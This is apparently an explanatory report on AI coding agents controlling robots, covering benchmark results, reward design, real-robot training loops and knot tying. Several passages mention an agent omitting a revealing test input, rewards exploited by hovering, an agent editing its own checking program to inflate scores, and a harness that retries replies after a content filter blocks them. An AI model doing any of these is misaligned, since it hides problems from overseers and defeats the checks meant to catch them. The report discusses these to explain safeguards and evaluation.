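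So the actual limits are the checks and restrictions around the machine. JPL's engineers decided what to transmit to Mars, and Ginkgo's staff decided which reagents GPT-5 could use. But most of these checks exist to catch honest mistakes, and they may work less well against a model that causes harm deliberately or a person who uses one to do so. Ginkgo's validation software checked whether the machines could carry out an experiment, not whether the product would be safe. In SemaPLC, the agent chooses the test inputs, so it could leave out the one that would reveal a problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its laboratory results may have implications for biosecurity.

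Even separate safety controllers can be hacked. In 2017, attackers installed malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and the plant shut down, so the protection worked, but the attackers had come close to the last automatic barrier.

The usual reply is that machines still depend on people to load, repair and supply them. The Ginkgo experiment supports this. Without staff to prepare cell extract and load plates, the laboratory would soon have stopped, however good GPT-5's designs were. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, but people had to buy them and could have refused, and most of the enzymes on its list were not for sale.

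Robots' poor dexterity is a strong argument against the idea that an AI system could run a factory or laboratory for long without human help. Clearing a jam or replacing a worn cable takes handwork that robots do badly. Poor dexterity also limits the possible harm, since a milling machine can ruin a workpiece but can't move from where it is installed.

Machines' dependence on people for supplies and repairs offers less protection against harm that happens quickly. A chemical plant normally runs with its tanks full, so a wrong command may need no further supplies to cause an accident, and repair crews arrive after the damage. The people who load a machine are a safeguard only if they know what it will do. A remote laboratory may run many experiments at once, and the person who puts a tray of reagents on a cart may not know what the finished mixture is for.

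Machines also vary widely in how long they can do without people. Most factories need someone within hours or days. Nobody has touched Perseverance since it landed in February 2021, and it was still driving in August 2026.

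## An exam of 1,156 simulated robot tasks

Factory controllers and laboratory robots work in surroundings that engineers have arranged for them. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents without that help by connecting them to 47 simulated robots, including arms, humanoids, robot dogs and a flying robot with an arm. The exam has 1,156 tasks grouped into 35 suites. The researchers built nine of the suites and adapted the other 26 from existing benchmarks, including RoboDojo and RoboLab.

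Most earlier tests fixed in advance how the model would control the robot. In the exam, the agent gets an instruction, a computer, a description of the robot and a time limit of between 30 minutes and four hours. It can choose each movement itself, write a program or train a policy. Software that the agent cannot change decides whether the task succeeded.

### Three settings

Each task comes in up to three versions, with the same starting scene and the same rule for success.

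In the Privileged Setting, the agent has full access to the simulator. It can read the exact position of every object and reset the task to its starting state any number of times. Its answer is usually a recorded list of motor commands, which the grading software replays in a fresh simulator. The software grades only the replay, so the agent gains nothing by moving an object without using the robot.

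In the Standard Setting, the simulator runs where the agent can't access it. The agent receives only what a robot's own equipment could measure, such as camera images, distances, and the position and effort of each joint. It gets no object positions and, with few exceptions, no contact forces. It can't reset the task, except in nine suites that allow 3 to 50 resets.

The Realtime Setting is the same as Standard, but the simulator keeps running while the model generates its response. If no new command arrives, the robot holds its last position. Wang and colleagues used this setting only for tasks in which something moves, such as catching a ball.

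In one task, a humanoid has to head a ball ten times in a row. Four agents managed all ten with full access. In the Standard Setting, where they could see the ball only in camera images and had five resets, the same four managed five, four, two and one.

The Standard Setting is still easier than a real robot in two ways. The simulator pauses between commands, so a thrown ball hangs in the air while the model generates its next command. In most suites, the simulator also reports when the task has succeeded. That report seems to matter little, because GPT-6 Astra did about as well in a run without it.

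### Results for eight agents

Wang and colleagues report results for a core set of 456 hard tasks. They left out tasks they judged easy, along with most of those that GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same family as Astra, solved in a trial run. Scores on the whole exam would therefore be higher. The screening may also have put Astra at a disadvantage, since related models probably tend to solve the same tasks.

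| Model | Harness | Standard (456 tasks) | Privileged (391 tasks) | Realtime (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 25% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity CLI | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Claude Code | 10% | 38% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity CLI | 6% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Claude Code | 4% | 9% | 2% |
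| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 3% | 17% | 2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Code | 2% | 10% | 0% |

The columns cover different sets of tasks. On the 391 tasks that have both versions, Astra solved 77% with full access and 30% with sensors only. With sensors only, it failed 191 of the 303 tasks it had solved with full access.

The models solved fewer tasks when the simulator didn't pause for them, and the drop was proportionally larger for Astra's closest rivals. On the 54 tasks with a Realtime version, Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without. Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

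Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them solved 64 (21%) of the Standard tasks that Astra failed. Luck, rather than different strengths, could explain much of the difference, because each agent attempted each task only once. When Astra repeated the tests under nearly the same conditions, it solved 14% to 28% of its own earlier failures, depending on the kind of failure.

Astra was also expensive, averaging $27 per Standard attempt at list prices, about four times as much as Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

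### The value of a second try

Full access gives the agent several advantages. To separate the effects of two of them, Wang and colleagues reran Astra on the 391 tasks, giving it exact object positions, unlimited resets, or both in addition to what it normally gets.

| What Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and exact object positions | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
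| Sensors, exact positions and unlimited resets | 68% |
| Full access | 77% |

The table starts at 28% instead of 30% because these runs used the Realtime version of 50 tasks. Runs that provided the objects' positions also provided their sizes and speeds, and runs that allowed resets also allowed saving the state of the simulation and returning to it later.

Exact positions added 17 percentage points and resets added 25. Together they added 40, close to the sum of 42, so they probably fix mostly different failures. The remaining nine points may come from other features of full access, such as moving the simulation forward one small step at a time or using ready-made planning functions.

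The agent used resets mainly to practise the hard parts. In the reset run, only 14% of its successes came on the first try, while 66% came on tries that started from a saved state. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each one on any try. If it has to start over after every failure, it will need an average of 62 tries at individual stages to finish the task, most of them repeats of stages it has already completed, compared with an average of ten if it can go back to the start of the failed stage.

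A real robot can't return to a saved state, so some mistakes can't be undone. In one task, the robot must wipe dust off a box and then tip a tray so that a potato rolls into the box, without ever touching the potato. With full access, Astra touched or flung the potato in its first three tries, reset the task, and succeeded with a new wrist angle. With sensors only, Astra touched the potato once with a finger while adjusting its grip on the tray, and failed the test even though the potato later reached the box.

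Even Astra's 34% on the core set includes some successes after practice, because some suites allow a few resets. On first tries alone, it succeeded 26% of the time. For a job that allows only one chance, 26% is probably the better estimate, though it may be slightly low, because an agent with resets left has less reason to be careful.

Trial and error can still work outside a simulator when failures are harmless. In a small demonstration with a real arm, Astra and Opus 5.5 each had eight trials at a buzz wire game, in which the arm must guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. A touch sounds a buzzer and ends the trial, but damages nothing. Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, and completed it twice. Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 62.5% but never completed the wire. Each agent played only one series of eight trials,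 so some of the improvement may be chance.

An agent could also practise on a simulated copy of its surroundings, but the copy would have to be accurate. For example, the pyramid program that Jia and colleagues prepared in simulation nearly always failed on the real robot.

The exam has the same limitation. Apart from the wire game, all its results come from simulation, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how well the simulated results predict success on real robots.

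### Why precise work suffers most

To find out where attempts went wrong, Wang and colleagues divided 427 of the core tasks into stages. Putting a tomato into a closed fridge, for example, has three stages: opening the door, getting the tomato inside and shutting the door. A coding agent then identified the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong.

The next table shows how often attempts failed at a stage once they had reached it. A stage counts as precise if it needs a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. It counts as coarse if the object only has to end up in a certain area or container, or if the robot only has to grasp something or work a door or button.

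| Stage | Type | Failure with full access | Failure with sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble parts | precise | 34% | 80% |
| Insert a part | precise | 25% | 62% |
| Catch something | precise | 18% | 57% |
| Hit something | precise | 11% | 55% |
| Put something into a container | coarse | 28% | 48% |
| Pick something up | coarse | 29% | 47% |
| Place something | coarse | 23% | 35% |
| Press a button or lever | coarse | 1% | 2% |

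With full access, attempts failed at 22% of both precise and coarse stages. With sensors only, they failed at 56% of precise stages and 38% of coarse ones. Part of this difference arises because different attempts reached different stages. When the same agent reached the same stage in both settings, restricting it to sensors still raised the failure rate more at precise stages (by 25 percentage points) than at coarse ones (by 15).

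In one assembly task, a robot hand has to fit the front guard of a fan onto the rear guard and close four clips. With full access, Opus 5.5 closed the two lower clips, fitted the guard and closed the upper clips. With sensors only, it closed the lower clips but held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, too far for it to fit, since the limit is 5 degrees. Opus 5.5 pushed anyway, the whole fan moved, and the attempt ended.

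Astra did better on the same test. It fitted the guard twice, but each time the guard stayed on for less than two seconds and came off with the fingers when the hand withdrew them.

Precise work suffers partly because it leaves less room for error. An agent that misjudges a position by a centimetre can still get a tomato into a fridge, but not a key into a lock. In a test with a key, Opus 5.5 was still about 9 millimetres off at its closest, and the key hit the face of the lock.

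If misjudged positions caused all of Astra's failures, exact positions would prevent them. Wang and colleagues tested this by counting how many of Astra's earlier failures became successes in each controlled run.

| What Astra had in the new run | 91 failures at precise stages | 97 failures at coarse stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only, with no report of success | 19% solved | 14% solved |
| Sensors and exact positions | 21% | 34% |
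| Sensors and unlimited resets | 36% | 44% |
| Sensors, exact positions and resets | 47% | 67% |
| Full access | 73% | 60% |

The first row shows roughly how many failures a second attempt alone would solve. Exact positions solved 20 percentage points more of the coarse failures than that, but only two points more of the precise ones. Resets helped with both kinds of failure.

This is probably because the agent often fails at a coarse stage when it doesn't know where something is, while at a precise stage it also has to know how the object will move when the robot pushes or grips it. For example, knowing the exact position of the fan guard doesn't tell the agent whether the guard will stick to the fingers when they let go. The agent can find out by trying, and then try a different release if it does. Practice is therefore one way to find the contact rule a program needs, at least for one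 object in one position.

With full access, Astra solved 73% of the failures at precise stages, a higher share than at coarse ones. It can therefore produce very exact movements if it can rehearse them. This is encouraging for robotic dexterity, but rehearsal would work less well in a kitchen than in a simulator. Most of the simulators give the same result whenever the robot repeats the same commands, so a motion that worked once will work again. RoboDojo's simulated cloth and liquids are less predictable, and real cloth is probably no more predictable. The exam offers the cloth and liquid tasks only in the Standard Setting.

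With both settings combined, attempts that reached a stage involving soft or loose materials, such as wiping, pouring or drawing, failed it 66% of the time. Many of these stages come from a suite in which a robot arm copies paintings and handwriting, so the figure is weak evidence about soft materials in general.

Different agents often failed at the same stage. In one task, the robot catches a thrown ball in a cup, pours it into a slot, and catches it again when it rebounds. With sensors only, seven of the eight agents made the first catch and none made the second. According to Opus 5.5, the second catch is possible only between about 1.3 and 1.6 seconds after the ball leaves the cup. Straightening the cup after pouring takes about 1.4 seconds, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.

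In one household task, by contrast, the agents failed in different ways. None managed to pack two apple halves, a sandwich, a cookie and a bottle of tea into a lunch box. Astra packed all the food, but its robot tipped over on the way to the fridge. Gemini 4 Argon packed the same food, then mistook a tall dark cabinet for the fridge and opened it. Opus 5.5 dropped the sandwich behind the box. Two weaker agents tipped their robots over within eight seconds, while still looking around the kitchen.

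At stages that required contact, the five weaker agents failed without touching anything 9% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the three strongest.

These labels are less reliable than the success rates. GPT-6.1 Sol, another relative of Astra, wrote most of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest and reviewed them all. People had checked earlier versions and corrected the instructions. The labels often could not distinguish a wrong estimate from a wrong movement, and they gave the cause of almost half of the failures only as "Control". The runs with added positions and resets are better evidence about causes, although they tested only Astra.

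### What the agents chose to do

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent sort 1,489 randomly chosen attempts by how the model controlled the robot. In the Standard Setting, 61% used direct control. With full access, 82% used a program, and in the Realtime Setting, 97% did. In most of those Realtime attempts, the program kept correcting the robot's movements while the model was thinking.

These choices make sense because language models reply slowly. The delay does little harm when the simulator waits for a reply, but it usually rules out direct control when the simulator keeps running. In a Realtime badminton match that it won 11–4, Astra wrote a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. At each pause in play, Astra read the program's records and improved the code.

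With full access, the agent can calculate with exact positions without first working them out from pictures. In one task, Astra had to put three bottles into a bin. With full access, it wrote a program that passed the bottles from one robot arm to the other in mid-air, and submitted its answer after five minutes. With sensors only, it moved the arms step by step and checked the cameras after each command. It knocked over a bottle, picked it up with the other arm, and finished about 30 seconds before the time limit.

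The agents chose their own methods, so these figures can't show which method would have worked best. Agents trained a policy in only six of the sampled attempts, but few tasks supplied both a graphics processor and training software. In a soccer task that did, agents usually trained a policy.

### The same model in another harness

Wang and colleagues also ran the three strongest models in other companies' harnesses, on the same 456 Standard tasks.

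| Model | In Codex | In Claude Code | In Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24% |

Astra was clearly ahead of both rivals in Codex but slightly behind them in Claude Code.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra. Codex and Claude Code each support only their own company's way of communicating with a model, so Wang and colleagues had to put translation software between the model and the harness, which may have caused some of Astra's loss. But Opus 5.5 did about equally well in both harnesses, so switching harnesses does not always lower performance. Gemini 4 Argon did better in Codex than in Google's own harness, partly because Codex resends the request when a content filter blocks one of the model's replies, while Google's harness ends the session.

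A test of a robot agent therefore measures the model and its harness together. The position paper *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) criticises benchmarks for not stating whether they test the model alone or the whole system.

### Hazardous and harmless requests

One suite, the Embodied Safety Exam, tests whether an agent can recognize when not to act. It pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones of the same kind, and the agent must refuse the hazardous ones and carry out the rest, so refusing everything won't earn a good score. Some hazards are hidden or appear only during the task.

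Earlier tests raised concerns about both obvious and hidden hazards. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a test of simulated household robots, the most cautious agent, which used the now very old GPT-4, refused only 10% of dangerous requests that described the task in detail. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, a 2025 study of 13 models, found that they often refused clearly unsafe commands but had trouble anticipating less obvious risks. SafeAgentBench tested agents that plan with ready-made actions, whereas in the newer suite the agent controls the robot itself and the grading software checks what physically happened.

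Wang and colleagues do not report how often each agent refused, but their totals limit how many safety tasks Astra could have passed. Of the 65 core tasks without a full-access version, 50 are safety tasks and 15 involve tuning a controller. Astra solved 37 of the 65, so it passed between 22 and 37 safety tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro solved 12, so it passed at most 12 safety tasks. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them passed 13 safety tasks that Astra failed.

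The eight agents together failed at least 314 of roughly 400 attempts at the safety tasks. An attempt also fails if the robot handles a harmless request badly, so the failures were not necessarily all dangerous. In one task, all eight agents failed to put the second of three spice jars on a tray. About a quarter of the failures are labelled as breaking a task rule, and 28% as misunderstanding or poor judgement.

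The agents did better in ManiGuard, a suite whose instructions state the safety rules. Among suites with at least five Standard tasks, it was the only one in which the three strongest agents succeeded in 60% or more of their attempts. ManiGuard has only seven core tasks, and they may be easier for other reasons, but the result fits the 2025 finding that models have more trouble with risks nobody has pointed out.

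## Coding agents that train a controller instead of writing one

Agents in the Embodied First Exam rarely trained a policy, and usually chose the movements themselves or wrote rules for choosing them. But some skills are too complicated to write as rules. For example, a robot hand with three fingers and a thumb may have to turn a cube without dropping it. At any moment, each of the four can be off the cube, pressing on it without slipping, or sliding across it, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A program would have to detect the current combination and choose a movement for each of the hand's 16 joints. Nobody has a list of such rules, and people who can turn a cube in their fingers can't explain exactly how they do it.

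It is much easier to write a program that measures how far the cube has turned. A network can then learn the movement by trial and error, with that measurement as its reward. The trained network is still a formula that turns sensor readings into motor commands, but it contains far too many numbers for a person or a language model to choose directly.

In this approach, the coding agent writes the reward, the simulation the robot practises in, and the tests that show whether it has learned the skill. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes this as acting "on the learning process rather than in the environment".

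### A reward for putting a pin in a hole

To train an arm to push a pin into a hole, the agent first writes the training environment. This code sets where the pin and the hole start, which sensor readings the network receives, and when an attempt ends. The agent then writes a reward, for example:

```python
def reward(tip, target, inserted):
    closeness = exp(-10 * distance(tip, target))
    return closeness + 5 * inserted
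```

Here `target` is the point inside the hole where the tip should end up, and `inserted` is 1 if the pin is in and 0 otherwise. With distances in metres, `closeness` is 1 at the target and 0.37 10 centimetres away from it. Without `closeness`, an untrained network would get no reward until it inserted a pin by chance, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

Training starts with a network that moves the arm more or less at random. The simulator runs many copies of the task, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make movements followed by a high reward more likely. The agent then tests the network from new starting positions, reads the results, changes the reward or the training settings, and trains again. Berman and colleagues had language models train controllers for legged robots this way.

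Training with this reward will tend to produce an arm that hovers over the hole and never inserts the pin. The network receives the reward at every step, perhaps 30 times a second, and an attempt ends after ten seconds or as soon as the pin is in. An arm that holds the pin one centimetre from the target for the full ten seconds therefore earns about 270 points, while one that inserts the pin after three seconds earns at most 95.

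One fix is to reward only progress, by replacing `closeness` with the change in closeness since the previous step. These changes add up to the final closeness minus the starting closeness, which can't exceed 1 however long the arm hovers. Inserting the pin then earns at least 5 points. The agent also needs a test separate from the reward, because with the flawed version the score would rise while no pin went in.

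### Eureka and DrEureka

Language models were already writing reward functions in 2023, when *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short description of a task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a network with each one. It then showed GPT-4 the best reward function and a record of how each part of it had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions for each task.

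According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards outperformed, on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. In the detailed results, Eureka was equal or better on 24 tasks, the same 83%, so some of those wins may be ties. The result is still impressive because the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards. With training in stages, a simulated five-fingered hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly. People defined success in code for every task, and GPT-4 had to find a way to achieve it.

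An example reward printed in the paper shows how easily a mistake can get through. It includes a penalty meant to stop the hand from spinning an object too fast. The penalty starts at a speed of 0.5 but shrinks as the speed rises, with the penalty term falling from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to nearly zero at 2.5. The search keeps a reward if the trained network scores well, even if the code doesn't do what its variable names suggest.

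High scores in simulation may also depend on movements that a real robot can't make. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often get a better score by overexerting its motors. They trained a walking policy with Eureka, and when they ran it on a real Unitree Go1 robot dog, the robot moved zero metres.

DrEureka added an instruction for GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, such as a penalty for high torque. It also added domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. If friction, mass and motor strength differ between simulated attempts, the network can't rely on exact values, and the real robot's values are more likely to be within the range the network has trained on.

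A wide range of friction values may include floors so slippery that the task is impossible to learn, while a narrow range may leave out the real floor. DrEureka therefore tested a first policy while changing one physical property at a time, recorded the values at which the policy still worked, and had GPT-4 choose ranges within those limits. Without this step, 15 of 16 policies made the real robot move jerkily and dangerously.

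On a five-metre track, DrEureka's 16 policies averaged 1.66 metres a second, compared with 1.32 for the policy trained with human-designed settings. The best reached 1.83, but finding it required trying all 16 on the robot, so the average is the fairer comparison. On a real robot hand, DrEureka's policies turned a cube by an average of 4.67 radians in up to 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the policy trained with human-designed settings. However, the hand dropped the cube after an average of 16 seconds with DrEureka's policies, whereas it kept hold of it for the full 20 with the other policy.

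The same method trained a robot dog to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human design to copy. An inaccurate simulator is evidently good enough for some skills. The one used here couldn't model the soft ball properly, but the real dog still stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, with a person holding a loose strap in case it fell. In an outdoor demonstration, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

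### The 99% pin box

GPT-4 filled a fixed role in those systems. General-purpose coding agents can also inspect files, run experiments and rewrite the training software. They started working with robots in this way in 2026, according to the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

In June, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, reported that such agents had reached 99% success on real robots at tasks such as organising a pin box. ENPIRE does without a simulator for these tasks and repeats a four-step loop on the robot itself:

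1. **Reset.** A program picks up a pin and holds it over a hole.
2. **Execution.** The current policy tries to insert the pin.
3. **Verification.** Another program checks the camera picture, the height of the gripper and the force on it to decide whether the pin is in.
4. **Refinement.** The agent studies the records and videos, then changes the policy or the way it is trained.

The hardware was eight identical stations, each with two six-jointed YAM arms, three or four cameras, a workstation with one graphics processor, and its own coding agent. The agents shared code, so an improvement found at one station could spread to the others. The grippers had a force limit, so a badly aimed pin would stall the arm instead of breaking something.

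To set up the loop, people first recorded a few minutes of successes and failures for each task and specified how accurate and fast the checking program had to be. The agents wrote the reset and checking programs and improved them with human feedback. Once these programs were finished, the agents could no longer change them. This restriction matters because an agent that could edit the checking program might raise its score without improving the robot. The agents also started with working software for training policies, which could mix recorded human demonstrations into the training.

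The 99% is the chance of completing the task within a run that allows eight retries, not the chance that a single try succeeds. If tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of them would still finish within eight tries 99% of the time. They are not independent, because the policy can respond to a miss, and Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is part of dexterity. But a factory that needs every pin to go in on the first try should not expect a 99% success rate.

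The pin task was also narrower than "organising a pin box" suggests. The reset program had already picked up and positioned the pin, so the policy practised only the insertion. The paper describes the holes as 4 millimetres in diameter in one place and as having 4 millimetres of clearance in another. The diameter is probably right, since 4 millimetres of clearance would make the task fairly easy.

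For the pins, the agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 94% would pass a single series of 50 trials about 5% of the time, and would be more likely to pass if the agents kept repeating the test until it did. So the result shows that the success rate is high, but not whether it is 99% or a few points lower.

Not every task in the 99% claim relied on a newly trained network. The agents trained networks for the pins, using both imitation of recorded examples and reinforcement learning. For Push-T, in which the arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, they first tried hand-written rules. These worked in simulation for all three agents, but two of the three failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied between trials. For the zip tie, the agent combined a VLA with code that moved the gripper above the scissors before it grasped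 them.

Within these limits, ENPIRE is strong evidence that an agent can improve precise contact skills on a real robot with little help after set-up. It was also fast, reaching near-perfect pin insertion in more than an hour and a half with one station and in about 40 minutes with eight. However, the eight stations together used roughly three times as much robot time as the one, and the amount of model output also grew faster than the number of robots.

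### A different 99%

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a figure of 99%, but it refers to something else, the average success rate on 80 simulated household tasks from LIBERO-PRO, using Claude Opus 5.5. Jia and colleagues used the ASPIRE method to prepare their fixed programs. ASPIRE doesn't train a network. Its agent writes a program, examines a record of every function call to find where the program failed, repairs it, and saves successful repairs as written notes for later tasks.

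In one simulated task, for example, a robot could see a radio but could not drive to it. The record showed that the program kept choosing a stopping point too close to the table, so the agent had the robot approach from other angles. Each finished LIBERO-PRO program was tested on 50 object arrangements that the agent had not seen while debugging.

ASPIRE's results suggest that tasks involving contact don't always require a trained controller. Its programs for fitting a nut onto a peg succeeded in 9% of simulated trials with Opus 4.6 and 100% with Opus 5.5. CaP-Agent0 scored zero on what is probably the same task, but unlike ASPIRE, it could not practise the task beforehand.

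On real arms the results were more mixed. Notes from simulation raised success at lifting a soda can from 13 to 19 of 20 trials, and at opening and pushing a drawer from 0 to 11. GPT-6 Astra also used ASPIRE to solve a Rubik's Cube with two arms. It failed in the first session, solved the cube in 39 minutes and five turns in the second, and took 77 minutes and 25 turns in the third. The cube can't have been thoroughly scrambled in the second session, since five turns solved it. The time per turn fell from 17 minutes to 3 over the three sessions. A person still gave the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene.

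### A soccer match with and without a graphics processor

The Embodied First Exam includes a simulated soccer match in which the agent must control every joint of two humanoid robots. The opposing team uses a trained policy. One version of the task supplies a graphics processor (GPU) and a reinforcement-learning library, and the other supplies neither. The table combines attempts in the Standard and Realtime settings.

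| | With GPU and library | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | 17 | 0 |
| Used that policy in the match | 14 | 0 |
| Scored at least one goal | 9 | 3 |
| Won | 4 | 0 |

All four wins came from trained policies. Without the GPU, agents wrote walking gaits by hand and often used a search program to tune them, which could work much worse than training. In its Standard attempt with the GPU, Astra trained walking and ball control, wrote the tactics as code, and won 10–8. In its Standard attempt without the GPU, its robots fell 59 times and lost 3–13.

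This one task can't show which difference mattered. The GPU version also came with copies of the match for training and an instruction that gave an example of how to train a walking policy. Agents may have trained policies mainly because the example showed them how. Separating the effects of these differences would require changing one at a time, on more than one task.

The difference in wins could also be luck. If the two versions were equally hard, all four wins would fall on the GPU side about one time in 19. Even that calculation wrongly assumes the attempts are independent. The same models played several times, so Wang and colleagues give no significance test.

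Agents with full access to the simulator won five more matches, three of them without a GPU. All of these winners had reused the opposing team's walking network, which came with the simulator. So having a good gait may matter more than training one. But full access also let these agents rehearse the exact match, which may have helped just as much.

### What still needs people

Training in simulation is cheap and fast, but a person usually has to get the trained policy working on a real machine. *HARBOR* (2026) describes a system in which agents set up the software, write the task and the reward, and train the policy in four simulators. To transfer policies to real robots, the system needs recorded movements from a user to tune the simulated physics, and human feedback to set the randomisation ranges. The policies had only moderate success on real robots.

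Another system had more encouraging results. In *From Digital to Physical* (2026), policies an agent developed succeeded 68% of the time on four real tasks, compared with 51% for standard policies with the same training budget. The advantage was larger than in simulation, so the agent had not merely exploited errors in the simulator. Some of the training used data from the real robots.

Simulator errors matter even more when the agent also designs the robot's body. For *RoboBuilder* (2026), researchers at MIT built robots that agents had designed to cross obstacles. None of the first 15 designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course. Once the agents could request measurements and learn from videos of real runs, 66% of simulated passes also worked in reality. The agents could correct many of their own failures from video, but people spent an estimated 240 hours building the 135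 robots.

ENPIRE avoids the transfer problem by practising on the real robot, but this limits practice to real time and the available hardware. Eight stations can make eight attempts at once, while a simulator can run thousands. Force limits on the grippers reduce damage but don't prevent wear. Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the robots, so the project still needed human labour even if the agents chose the experiments.

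The agents wrote the programs that judge success in ENPIRE, but people supplied the labelled examples used to test them. If a program wrongly accepts failed attempts, the network learns to repeat them, and the reported success rate is inflated. For the zip tie, the agent used two camera views because a loose strap could look fastened from one side.

Resetting is likely to limit this method most, because some tasks are harder to reset than others. An arm can pull a pin out of a hole and try again within seconds, but it can't restore a zip tie it has cut, so someone has to supply new ones. A robot that practises tying knots would have to untie every successful one, which may be harder than tying it.

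## Tying knots and lacing shoes

Tying a knot is hard for a robot, mainly because a rope has no fixed shape, so the six numbers that give a rigid object's position and orientation can't describe it. *TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) models a rope as a chain of short links and stores three coordinates for every joint, counting the two ends as joints. A chain of 20 links therefore needs 63 numbers for its position alone. When a gripper moves one link, the others follow in a way that depends on the rope's stiffness and its friction with the table.

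A knot depends on the order in which the rope passes over and under itself, not on most of those numbers. This order stays the same when someone stretches or turns the rope. But a robot has to get each crossing right, and where two strands of a 4-millimetre rope cross, their centres differ in height by only about 4 millimetres. If the robot misjudges which strand is higher, it will tie a different knot or none.

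### An overhand knot, crossing by crossing

The overhand knot is the simplest knot, and people usually start tying a shoe with one. The table shows one way a robot with two grippers can tie it in a rope lying straight on a flat surface under a camera.

| Step | What the grippers do | Crossings | What the camera can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry the right end round in a curve and lay it across the rope, which closes a loop | 1 | the strand underneath the crossing |
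| 2 | Lift the near edge of the loop, push the end underneath, let go, and pick the end up again inside the loop | 2 | the end while it is under the edge |
| 3 | Lay the end over the far edge of the loop | 3 | any crossing behind a gripper |
| 4 | Pull both ends | 3 | how tight each strand is, and where the strands grip one another |

Step 2 is the awkward one, because a gripper that moves a piece of rope normally leaves it on top of whatever is already there. To get the end underneath, the robot has to hold up the edge of the loop or lay that edge over the end. If the robot lets go of the end, it has to find the end again, and a soft end may have moved.

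Each of the three crossings can go two ways, so the same drawing has eight versions. Only two of them are knots, the left-handed and right-handed overhand knots, in which the rope goes alternately over and under. The other six come undone when someone pulls the ends. For example, if the end goes over the near edge in step 2 instead of under it, it lies on top at all three crossings and nothing holds it. A robot that gets each crossing right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will tie the intended knot 73% of the time.

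Freund and colleagues count one possible arrangement for a rope with no crossings, four with one crossing, dozens with two and hundreds with three.

Tightening adds a problem that a drawing of the crossings leaves out. When a rope bends around something, friction uses up part of the pull. The capstan equation gives the force that reaches the other side:

T_far = T_pull · e^(−μφ),

where μ is the friction coefficient and φ is the total angle of the bend in radians. With μ at 0.3, a rope that makes one full turn passes on only 15% of the pull. With μ at 0.15, it passes on 39%. A knot is more complicated because the rope bends around itself, but the effect is similar. If the strands grip one another too early, the knot locks in the wrong shape, and if they grip too little, it slips.

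### Arranging, tightening, untying and threading

Reports about robots that "tie" things often confuse four jobs. Arranging a knot means getting the crossings right while the rope is loose. Tightening means pulling the rope into its final shape without letting it lock too early or fall apart. Untying a knot usually means loosening it first and then removing the crossings. Threading means pushing the end of a lace through an eyelet, which takes millimetre accuracy but leaves no knot, so the lace can be pulled straight out again.

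In December 2025, the Chinese technology company ByteDance presented a robot that threads shoelaces. Zhao's (2025) report for the broadcaster CGTN correctly describes threading in the text, but its headline, *China develops world's first robot that can tie shoelaces*, incorrectly describes tying. The headline is also wrong about "first", because a Google DeepMind robot had tied a shoelace in a bow more than a year earlier.

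### Tying knots without sensors

One way to deal with what a camera can't see is to build a device that works without vision. Wang, Bell and Balkcom, in *Towards arranging and tightening knots and unknots with fixtures* (2015), 3D-printed blocks with a channel inside that follows the path of a knot. Compressed air pushes a string through the channel, so the string makes every crossing in the right order.

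The block then has to come off without cutting the string. The design puts the parts of the channel that cross over others in a top layer and the parts that cross under in a bottom layer, connected by vertical sections. The top piece lifts off, the bottom piece drops away, and the middle layer splits and slides out sideways. In an earlier thesis, Bell proved that four pieces are enough for any mathematical knot, as long as the string's ends are joined outside the block.

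The string now hangs loosely around a set of rods, and two small motors pull its ends. The rods keep the strands apart until the knot is nearly tight, so friction can't lock it too early. This matters for decorative knots such as the cloverleaf, which tightened into the wrong shape when the researchers pulled its ends without the rods.

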